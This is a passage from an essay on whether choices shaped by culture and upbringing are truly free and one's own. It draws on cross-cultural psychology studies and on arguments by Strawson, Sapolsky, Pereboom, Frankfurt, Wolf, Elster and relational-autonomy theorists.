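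Other researchers have tested this last finding the most. FORRT's database of replications lists a mixed result for *What Counts as a Choice?* from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries. Once the researchers took the importance of the acts into account, Indians were no less likely to see an act as a choice when it was personal than when it involved others. FORRT lists a 2019 replication by Safin and colleagues as successful. Many Labs 2 was not designed to test the basic difference between Americans and Indians, so its mixed result does not affect that finding.

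People may also disagree about what the options are. In a blog post about a talk by the psychologist Sheena Iyengar, Ethan Zuckerman writes that she offered Russian speakers seven kinds of soda, and they told her this was no choice because it was all soda. When she added juice and water, they saw three options.

These experiments show that culture affects what people *call* a choice, which may differ from how deciding feels. In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) found that Indians and North Americans formed preferences among consumer products at similar speeds, but the North Americans' choices matched their preferences more closely. Someone who picks a shirt to please her sister may feel as strongly as anyone else that she is the one picking it.

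The same caution applies to an experiment Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999. Children aged seven to nine in San Francisco solved anagrams. Some chose the topic themselves, and others heard that the experimenter or their mother had chosen it. White American children solved about two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when someone else chose. Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, and worst when they believed the experimenter had. In a second experiment, with a computer game, Asian American children also did best when they thought their classmates had chosen. The children differed in what motivated them, but Iyengar and Lepper did not measure whether those whose mothers chose the topic felt any less able to choose.

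### Children in Nepal, China and the United States

Studies of children can show which ideas about choice come early and which develop later in some places than in others. In *A comparison of American and Nepalese children's concepts of freedom of choice* (2013), Chernyak, Kushnir and colleagues interviewed children aged 4 to 11. An earlier report on the research, *A Comparison of Nepalese and American Children's Concepts of Free Will* (2011), gives figures for 52 children from Nepal and 32 from the United States. The children heard about characters who always do something one way but want to do it differently today, and said whether the characters could.

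| What the character wants to do | American children who said yes | Nepalese children who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Something ordinary, such as drawing with a pencil instead of a pen | 91% | 88% |
| Something physically impossible, such as walking through a wall | 6% | 33% |
| Something they don't know how to do, such as drawing an animal they have never seen | 31% | 35% |

The children largely agreed about these cases. However, a third of the Nepalese children said that something impossible could be done, so some of them may have misunderstood the questions or liked saying yes. The children disagreed about acts that break rules or hurt others, such as a boy wearing his sister's dress or making a friend cry. Older American children were more likely than younger ones to say that a character could do such things, but older Nepalese children were not.

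However, the children were asked whether the character "can" do it, which may mean "is able to" or "is allowed to". A ten-year-old in Kathmandu who says that a boy can't wear his sister's dress may mean only that people would disapprove. If so, the study shows that the children learned different rules, or took them more or less seriously, but not that they had different ideas of choice.

Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, avoided this problem by asking about wishes instead of rules. They compared 67 children in Beijing with 66 in Berkeley, California, all aged 4 or 6. They asked some children about a doll called Nini and others about themselves. In Nini's version, one type of question was whether she could choose to eat soup that she found disgusting or had to leave it. The other was whether she could choose not to eat a delicious cake or had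 to eat it. Each type had two questions, so scores ran from 0 to 2.

American and Chinese children were equally willing to say that someone could choose to do something unpleasant. But for resisting something pleasant, the American children averaged 1.15 and the Chinese children 0.46. Translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because 29 other Chinese children, asked in the same way about ordinary acts such as sitting down, nearly always said that people could choose to do them. Chinese children also don't seem to have less self-control. They did better than American children on self-control tests in earlier studies, though those were not the children Wente and colleagues studied. If children noticed their own self-control and concluded that they had a choice, we would expect the Chinese children to score higher. These results are fairly good evidence that children's ideas about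 choice come partly from other people.

The children's explanations are even more relevant to the feeling of openness. Most of those who said that someone could choose otherwise gave a reason why she might, such as being too full for cake. This is close to Mill's view that we imagine acting differently only by imagining different wishes or circumstances. Explanations like "you can choose even if you don't want to" accompanied only 14% of the American answers in favour of choice and 4% of the Chinese ones. The stronger idea, that a person could choose either way with all her wishes the same, may therefore be the part of the sense of choice that depends most on culture. But only 10 American and 3 Chinese children expressed it, and a four-year-old may feel something that she can't yet put into words.

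One result fits Prinz's theory that people see a will in others first. When asked about doing something unpleasant, children in both countries were more likely to say that Nini had a choice (1.43) than that they had one themselves (0.91). But their answers showed no such difference for resisting temptation, and children may also find it easier to imagine a doll swallowing disgusting soup than swallowing it themselves.

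### What people share across cultures

Adults in very different societies believe in something like free will. In a 2010 survey by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, cited by Wente and colleagues, most respondents in India, Hong Kong, Colombia and the United States thought that earlier events do not fully determine human decisions. *The Freedom to Pursue Happiness* reports that 85% of the Chinese adolescents studied counted as believers in free will when they had to choose between it and determinism. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* describes a survey in six countries, including Japan, Mexico and South Africa, in which adults consistently thought that children acquire the ability to make choices as they grow up.

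The largest comparison, reported in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2019), surveyed thousands of people in 20 countries and 16 languages and also found a difference. Some participants judged a person who had no alternative but was still the source of his acts, as in Frankfurt's example. Others judged a person in a deterministic universe, who also had no alternative and who, the researchers assumed, was not the ultimate source of his acts. In most regions people ascribed more free will to the first person. In Asian countries it made little difference whether the person was the source of his acts, perhaps because people there more often explain behaviour by the situation. More reflective participants gave more weight to being the source, even in Asia.

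The belief that people can choose is very widespread, though its details vary. This does not show that the belief is innate. Adults everywhere may teach it because anyone who raises children has to distinguish what a child does on purpose from what happens by accident.

### Learned does not mean false

Even if people learn their whole sense of choice from others, they could still be right. Children have to learn to read, but the words they learn to see are really there. Seven times eight would be 56 even if no school taught it. People also learn false things from others. A child who grows up among people who blame witches for illness may see a sick cow as bewitched.

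Mistakes in reading are easier to discover than mistakes in seeing witchcraft. A child who reads "horse" as "house" soon finds that the story makes no sense. But when someone blames a witch for a cow's illness, nothing that happens to the cow corrects the belief, because recovery is taken to mean that the witch has relented and death that she has not. To debunk the sense of choice, an illusionist therefore has to show that people would have learned it in the same way if it had been false.

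Much of what children learn about choice does not fit that description. When a cup falls off the table, adults can often tell whether the child pushed it or bumped into it, and they correct her if she confuses the two. Children also notice real obstacles. Wente and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which American four-year-olds said that a girl who stepped off a stool could have stayed on it, but not that she could have floated in the air. They also said that they could not have chosen to copy a drawing they hadn't seen. Adults also respond to obstacles. In *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games*, people expressed less belief in free will after a game that limited their options than after one that let them choose freely. But having no choice at all lowered their belief no further than having a limited one.

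The debunking argument is much stronger against the belief that one could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same. Nobody can live through the same moment twice, so no parent or teacher has ever been able to correct a child about this. The same is true of the belief that a conscious decision comes before the brain begins to prepare an act, which nobody could check before brain recordings existed. If people acquired these beliefs only from others, their holding them is not evidence for or against them.

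Some of the lessons may also come from doubtful theories. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* reports that in representative surveys in the United States and Singapore, belief in free will was most consistently associated with dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body. If people feel free because they have learned that a soul moves the body, then a reason to doubt the soul is also a reason to doubt the feeling. But the surveys can't show which belief comes first, and people may be drawn to dualism because they already feel free.

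Illusionists in the tradition of Althusser would add that the belief in choice serves those in power. Savani's dissertation gives them some support. When experimenters led Americans to see another person's acts as choices, the Americans became more likely to blame victims for their misfortunes and to oppose policies that benefit society but restrict individual liberty. This is a reason to suspect that people sometimes see more choice than there is. However, a belief can be useful to those in power and still be true.

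### Can a society make choice real?

If Prinz is right, other people give a child new ways to control her behaviour, as well as a picture of herself as someone who chooses. They keep asking why she did something, so she comes to expect the question and eventually asks it herself before she acts. She can then drop an idea if she finds no good reason for it, or make a plan and keep to it. This ability is no less real because others taught it to her, just as someone who learned to swim from her mother can really swim.

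People sometimes compare free will to money, arguing that both are social institutions and both are real. A banknote can buy bread only because people accept it. Part of choosing works this way. The student's click on a button counts as an application because universities treat it as one. But general agreement, which is enough to give a banknote its value, cannot give people every power they believe they have. Treating a child as able to wait for a sweet may help her learn to wait, but treating her as able to fly would not help her fly. If determinism is true, no upbringing could make more than one future possible.

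A socially made capacity for choice would therefore be real in the sense that matters to most compatibilists, who care whether people can respond to reasons. It would satisfy libertarians only if some of the choices it produced were undetermined. How much of it people had would also depend on how others had treated them. Parents who made every decision for their daughter and never asked for her reasons would have left her less able to choose, even if she felt free when the application form arrived.

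## Can a choice be one's own if upbringing made the person who chose?

Even parents who ask their daughter for her reasons help make her who she is. The student's liking for biology comes partly from them, and so, probably, does her habit of thinking before she acts. If she chose medicine because of who she is, and other people made her who she is, it is unclear how far the choice came from her. The British philosopher Galen Strawson thinks this problem affects everyone, however good their upbringing.

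### Nobody makes herself from nothing

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the Basic Argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, for example on her values and wishes.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
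3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. But she could make such a choice only if she already had some values and preferences to guide it.
5. She would have to be truly responsible for those too, so she must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
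7. So nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

Suppose the student notices at sixteen that she worries too much about her mother's approval, and trains herself to be more independent. She has partly made herself, but she tried because she already admired independent people, and she succeeded because she was already persistent. If she also cultivated those traits, she did so because of earlier ones, and so on back to traits that came from her genes and her first years. The argument does not depend on determinism, because if a random event in her brain had made her independent, she would be no more responsible for that than for her genes.

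Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make sense of eternal punishment in hell for some people and eternal reward in heaven for others. Compatibilists reply that nothing could meet this standard, so we lose nothing by failing to meet it. A similar standard would imply that bakers don't make bread, because they don't create the wheat from nothing.

Strawson agrees that nothing could meet the standard, but thinks it is the one most people have in mind. In his example, someone on her way to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note passes a person collecting for Oxfam. Whether to give seems entirely up to her, so that she will be ultimately responsible for what she does, and it still seems that way even if she accepts the Basic Argument. Strawson found that the argument convinced almost all his students, and only two rejected it in fifteen years. Yet in the interview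 *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he admits that he cannot live with its conclusion from day to day.

Hartman answers in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. People may blame a bully less when they learn that his father beat him, but they thank a generous friend without asking whether she chose to become generous. This seems right, and it makes step 2 doubtful for everyday praise and blame. But it does not show that anyone has responsibility of the heaven-and-hell kind. If the student feels that she is the ultimate source of her own character, she is wrong. Strawson concedes that people don't normally believe they made themselves, and claims only that they experience themselves rather as if they had.

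### From seconds to centuries

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky fills in the history behind the chooser. In his book *Determined* (2023), he starts with an act and works backwards through its causes. Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, does the same for a customer ordering chocolate ice cream:

| Time before the order | What could affect it |
|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | The smell of chocolate in the shop |
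| Hours to days | Stress hormones that make her less willing to risk a new flavour |
| Years to decades | A trauma that left her too anxious to enter the shop at all |
| Fetal life to adolescence | The growth of her frontal cortex, which she needs in order to keep to a diet |
| Conception | Genes for the taste receptors on her tongue |
| Centuries | Ancestors who kept no animals and left her a culture in which only infants have milk |

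In the book, Sapolsky challenges believers in free will to find a neuron or a brain that produces behaviour independently of this whole history. He also imagines a graduation ceremony at which someone is emptying the bins. He argues that if that person and a graduate had swapped genes, wombs and childhoods, each would now be in the other's place.

Many philosophers accept that no such neuron exists but deny that free will requires one. Fischer, in a review of *Determined*, complains that Sapolsky defines free will as requiring indeterminism and so never argues against compatibilism. Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, points out that someone can say without contradiction that she learned from her mother and still chose of her own free will. He would not want to make decisions uninfluenced by his parents, his teachers or his own preferences. In his own theory, a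 choice may be free when a person is torn between equally good options and nothing determines which she takes, though he thinks nobody knows whether such choices occur. On this theory, the student's upbringing could have ensured that she would be torn between medicine and history without determining which she chose.

Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does “Free Will” Mean?*, asked 197 Americans whether various influences rule out free will.

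| Influence | Said the person had free will |
|---|---|
| Tastes in films that people do not fully control | 92% |
| An advertisement that made people 3% more likely to book a holiday | 87% |
| A gene that makes people 5% more likely to graduate from college | 79% |
| Neurons in the visual cortex | 73% |
| A drug and a brain implant that force a man to keep someone else's money | 18% |

Most people evidently do not think free will requires complete independence from such influences. But the drug was the only influence in the survey that determined what someone did, whereas Sapolsky claims that all such influences together determine what people do. The participants might have answered differently about a person whose whole history left her only one possible choice.

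Sapolsky replies that ordinary opinion is a poor guide, since many people in the seventeenth century thought slavery acceptable. He grants that people often choose what they want, without coercion and knowing what will follow, but argues that they cannot choose what to want, and that this matters more when we judge their lives. Clark defends him on similar grounds in *What's Wrong With Determinism?*. He thinks compatibilists focus on a person's present ability to reason and pay too little attention to how she came to have it, which makes it easier to overlook the poverty or neglect behind a crime.

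This defence answers the charge that Sapolsky attacks a freedom nobody wants, but it turns his argument into a version of Strawson's. Biology supports the claim that people do not create their own values, but it cannot show that responsibility requires them to. Strawson defended that requirement by appealing to what most people think about responsibility, and Sapolsky cannot make the same appeal if he also dismisses ordinary opinion.

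Sapolsky also argues from the history of medicine. People stopped blaming those with epilepsy when they learned what causes seizures, and he expects understanding to remove blame for everything else in the same way. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. A seizure excuses someone because it does not come from her practical reasoning, whereas other causes work through that reasoning. An article in The Conversation compares two people who fail to save a drowning child. Only the one who is tied up with a rope has an excuse, even though earlier causes have made the other not care.

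Even *Determined by Robert Sapolsky*, Badger's largely admiring review, notes that we still need words for the difference between people who can control their emotions and people who cannot. Sapolsky accepts that the difference exists. One recovering alcoholic can sit in a bar and drink soda water, while another knows he has to avoid the whole street, but Sapolsky argues that neither chose how much self-control to have.

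### Professor Plum's four histories

Derk Pereboom argues directly that determinism is incompatible with responsibility, which Fischer says Sapolsky fails to do. He describes four versions of a man called Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each version, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists usually propose. He wants to have the desire he acts on, he is often but not always selfish, and he would have acted differently if he had seen stronger reasons to.

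| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly enough to kill | Why the verdict should carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate | This is the starting point: he seems not to be responsible |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | It cannot matter how long before the act they intervened |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist | It cannot matter whether they used technology or ordinary upbringing |
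| 4 | He grew up normally in a deterministic world | It cannot matter whether anyone intended the result |

If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, he is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. The daughter whose parents rewarded every sign of interest in medicine and ignored everything else is in a situation close to Plum's in Case 3. If Pereboom is right, she is as much the author of her choice as a student with an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, but neither has the control that responsibility requires.

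Michael McKenna's *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008) accepts that Plum is responsible either in all four cases or in none, and defends his responsibility in all of them. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* explains that McKenna reasons from Case 4 back to Case 1. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, since that is the question in dispute. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should not deny it in Case 1 either. McKenna adds that religious converts and new parents sometimes change deeply without having foreseen or controlled the change, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. Pereboom answers that an open-minded person should be willing to learn from clearer examples, such as Case 1.

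McKenna shows that the four cases can settle the question only if we have a firm judgment about one of them. But most people are more confident that Plum is excused in the button case than that he is responsible under ordinary determinism, which counts against McKenna's reply.

Other compatibilists agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 but look for a difference between that case and the later ones. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that someone under direct manipulation isn't exercising his own agency at all, whereas ordinary deterministic causes leave it intact. Turyn (2026) argues in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to decide for reasons. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping stops it from breaking. Similarly, a paramedic handcuffed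 to a streetlight still has the ability to save lives, but we don't blame her for failing to use it. On Turyn's account, the button interferes with Plum's ability to reason as he otherwise would, while determinism as such doesn't interfere with anything.

Pereboom objects that outside influences often affect people without excusing them. A sports fan whose team has just lost may behave worse than usual, but we still blame him. Turyn replies that the fan could have foreseen his bad temper, or that he is a little less to blame.

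The difference Turyn identifies is between Cases 1 and 2, so he concludes that the programmed Plum is responsible. The same reasoning would make the Plum trained by his community responsible too. But De Marco and Cyr describe a general weakness of such replies. Whenever a compatibilist names something that the manipulated person lacks, an opponent can invent a new case in which he has it.

Alfred Mele's examples suggest that something other than determinism troubles people about Case 1. Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, goes to bed, and while she sleeps psychologists replace her values with those of a killer. The next day she murders a neighbour, calmly and for reasons she now accepts. Most people will think she is not responsible. She still does not seem responsible if her new values leave it undetermined which of two neighbours she will kill, or whether she will faint before deciding.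 The same is true if a freak electromagnetic storm changes her instead of the psychologists. The trouble seems to be that her values were replaced overnight and she had no chance to assess them.

A hard incompatibilist like Pereboom can welcome the undetermined version, since he thinks that indeterminism does not make people responsible either. But that version weakens his claim that determinism best explains the verdict on Case 1. It also suggests judging Case 3 by whether the upbringing allowed the child to assess the values she was given, since upbringings differ in this.

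### When does conditioning take a choice away?

Harry Frankfurt, who devised the example of the hidden device, looked only at how a person's desires fit together when she acts. In a 1971 article, he described two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it did not move him, so he does not take the drug of his own free will. The other is glad to have the craving and would renew it if it faded. Each has a higher-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to act on. Frankfurt held that an act is a person's own if she endorses the desire behind it, as the second addict does, and that it makes no difference where her desires came from.

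But conditioning can produce the endorsement too. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, gives the example of JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator. JoJo admires his father, spends his days watching him rule, and grows up to have people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. He is wholly content with his desires, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. In her view, responsibility requires people to be sane, meaning able to understand the world and to tell right from wrong, but does not require them to create themselves, which is impossible.

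Wolf relied on what she took to be most people's intuitions about JoJo. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker collected people's actual judgements, which did not support her assumption. Her test may still be right, but it is hard to apply, because JoJo might be able to see that torture is wrong and just not bother to think about it.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think responsibility requires guidance control, which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the act must respond to reasons. It must recognise them in a pattern that others can understand, and in at least one possible situation a good enough reason would have led to a different act. Second, the process must be the person's own, which depends on her history. As she grows up, she must come to see, on the basis of evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may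 fairly praise or blame her for them. Parents normally teach this by praising and scolding. On this theory, upbringing is part of what makes a choice someone's own, so Clark's complaint that compatibilists neglect history does not apply. Pereboom replies that a manipulated Plum could also have a history of this kind.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined what people want, using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called a preference adaptive if a person has come, without intending or noticing it, to want only what she can get. Deliberately learning to like what one has is different, because the person directs it. As a partial test, Elster suggested that if someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, her wish to do it cannot be the result of having no choice. It is also a bad sign if her preference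 reverses as soon as her options change.

Adaptive preferences matter most where people have little. A woman who has never been allowed to own property may say she does not want any, and a government that counts only what people say they want will conclude that nothing is wrong. Serene Khader warns against assuming that such women cannot think for themselves. Someone who accepts an unfair arrangement may have correctly judged that refusing would leave her worse off.

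Feminist philosophers have also attacked the idea that a choice is one's own only to the extent that other people had no part in it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) gave the alternative its usual name. On this view, people become able to run their own lives through relationships, which can also damage that ability. Diana Meyers describes autonomy as a set of skills, such as imagining alternatives and noticing one's own discontent, which girls have often had less encouragement to practise. Paul Benson adds that a person must regard herself as fit to answer for her actions. A husband who persuades his wife that she is losing her mind takes away that confidence, even if she can still reason.

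These philosophers disagree about which choices can be autonomous. Some consider only how a person reached her view, so they accept that a woman could autonomously choose a life of obedience. Marina Oshana replies that someone who lives under another's control is not autonomous, however willingly she entered that life. Stoljar argues that a wish is not autonomous if it rests on a false and oppressive norm, such as the idea that a woman is worth less without children. Her view explains why some sincere wishes seem suspect, but it makes autonomy depend on having correct beliefs, and surely a choice based on a mistaken belief can still be one's own.

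### Two upbringings

The student whose parents talked about medicine over dinner does fairly well on all these tests. She knew she could apply for history, spent weeks comparing the two degrees, and would probably have reconsidered if the day on the ward had gone badly. But if dread of disappointing her mother moved her, and she would be dismayed to discover this, then by Frankfurt's test the choice was less her own than she thought.

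Now suppose her parents had punished dissent. When she said at twelve that she wanted to be a historian, they threw out her history books and did not speak to her for a week. She learned to keep quiet about it, and after a few years the wish was gone. At eighteen she applies for medicine without hesitating and says she has never wanted anything else.

| Test | Parents who discussed medicine | Parents who punished dissent |
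|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she endorse the desire that moves her? | Yes, unless it was a dread she would disown | Yes, wholeheartedly |
| Wolf: can she understand her situation and tell right from wrong? | Yes | Yes, unless fear has left her unable to see anything good in other lives |
| Fischer and Ravizza: does she respond to reasons, with a suitable history? | Yes | Probably, if fainting at the sight of blood would make her reconsider |
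| Elster: did she stop wanting what she could not have? | No | Very likely |
| Relational autonomy: did others help her to think and answer for herself? | Yes, if they listened to her answers | No, at least about her career |

The second student passes the first three tests, or most of them, and does badly on the last two. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Frankfurt, Wolf, and Fischer and Ravizza mainly wanted to know when people are responsible, whereas Elster and the feminists asked whether people's lives are their own. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has argued that victims of manipulation may lack autonomy and still be responsible. The parents' treatment of the second student would be a poor excuse for cheating in her anatomy exam, but it is a much better reason to doubt that studying medicine was her own idea.

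Frankfurt's test seems the least adequate for judging whether the second student's choice was her own, because the punishment worked by removing the wish that would have made her uneasy. Elster's test explains more, but it needs care too, because many people lose a childhood ambition without being forced to, and the first student may have given up plenty of her own. The second student's choice is open to doubt because she lost her ambition through fear and nobody let her find out whether it was worth keeping.

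Both students' choices have earlier causes, and if determinism is true, both upbringings guaranteed the result. So having causes cannot explain why the second student is less the author of her choice than the first. Strawson and Sapolsky would point out that neither student chose her parents and that the first was lucky. That is true, and it is a good reason not to look down on the second. But the first student's ability to weigh her own wishes is just as real even though she acquired it by luck.

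However, the feeling that a choice is one's own does not distinguish the two cases, since the second student never hesitated and feels it at least as strongly as the first. A change in her circumstances would be better evidence. If she moves to another city, stops depending on her parents' money and still wants to be a doctor after a year among historians, the wish is probably hers by now, whatever its origin. If she starts buying history books again, that suggests her choice depended on her old circumstances, which she could not have learned from how it felt.
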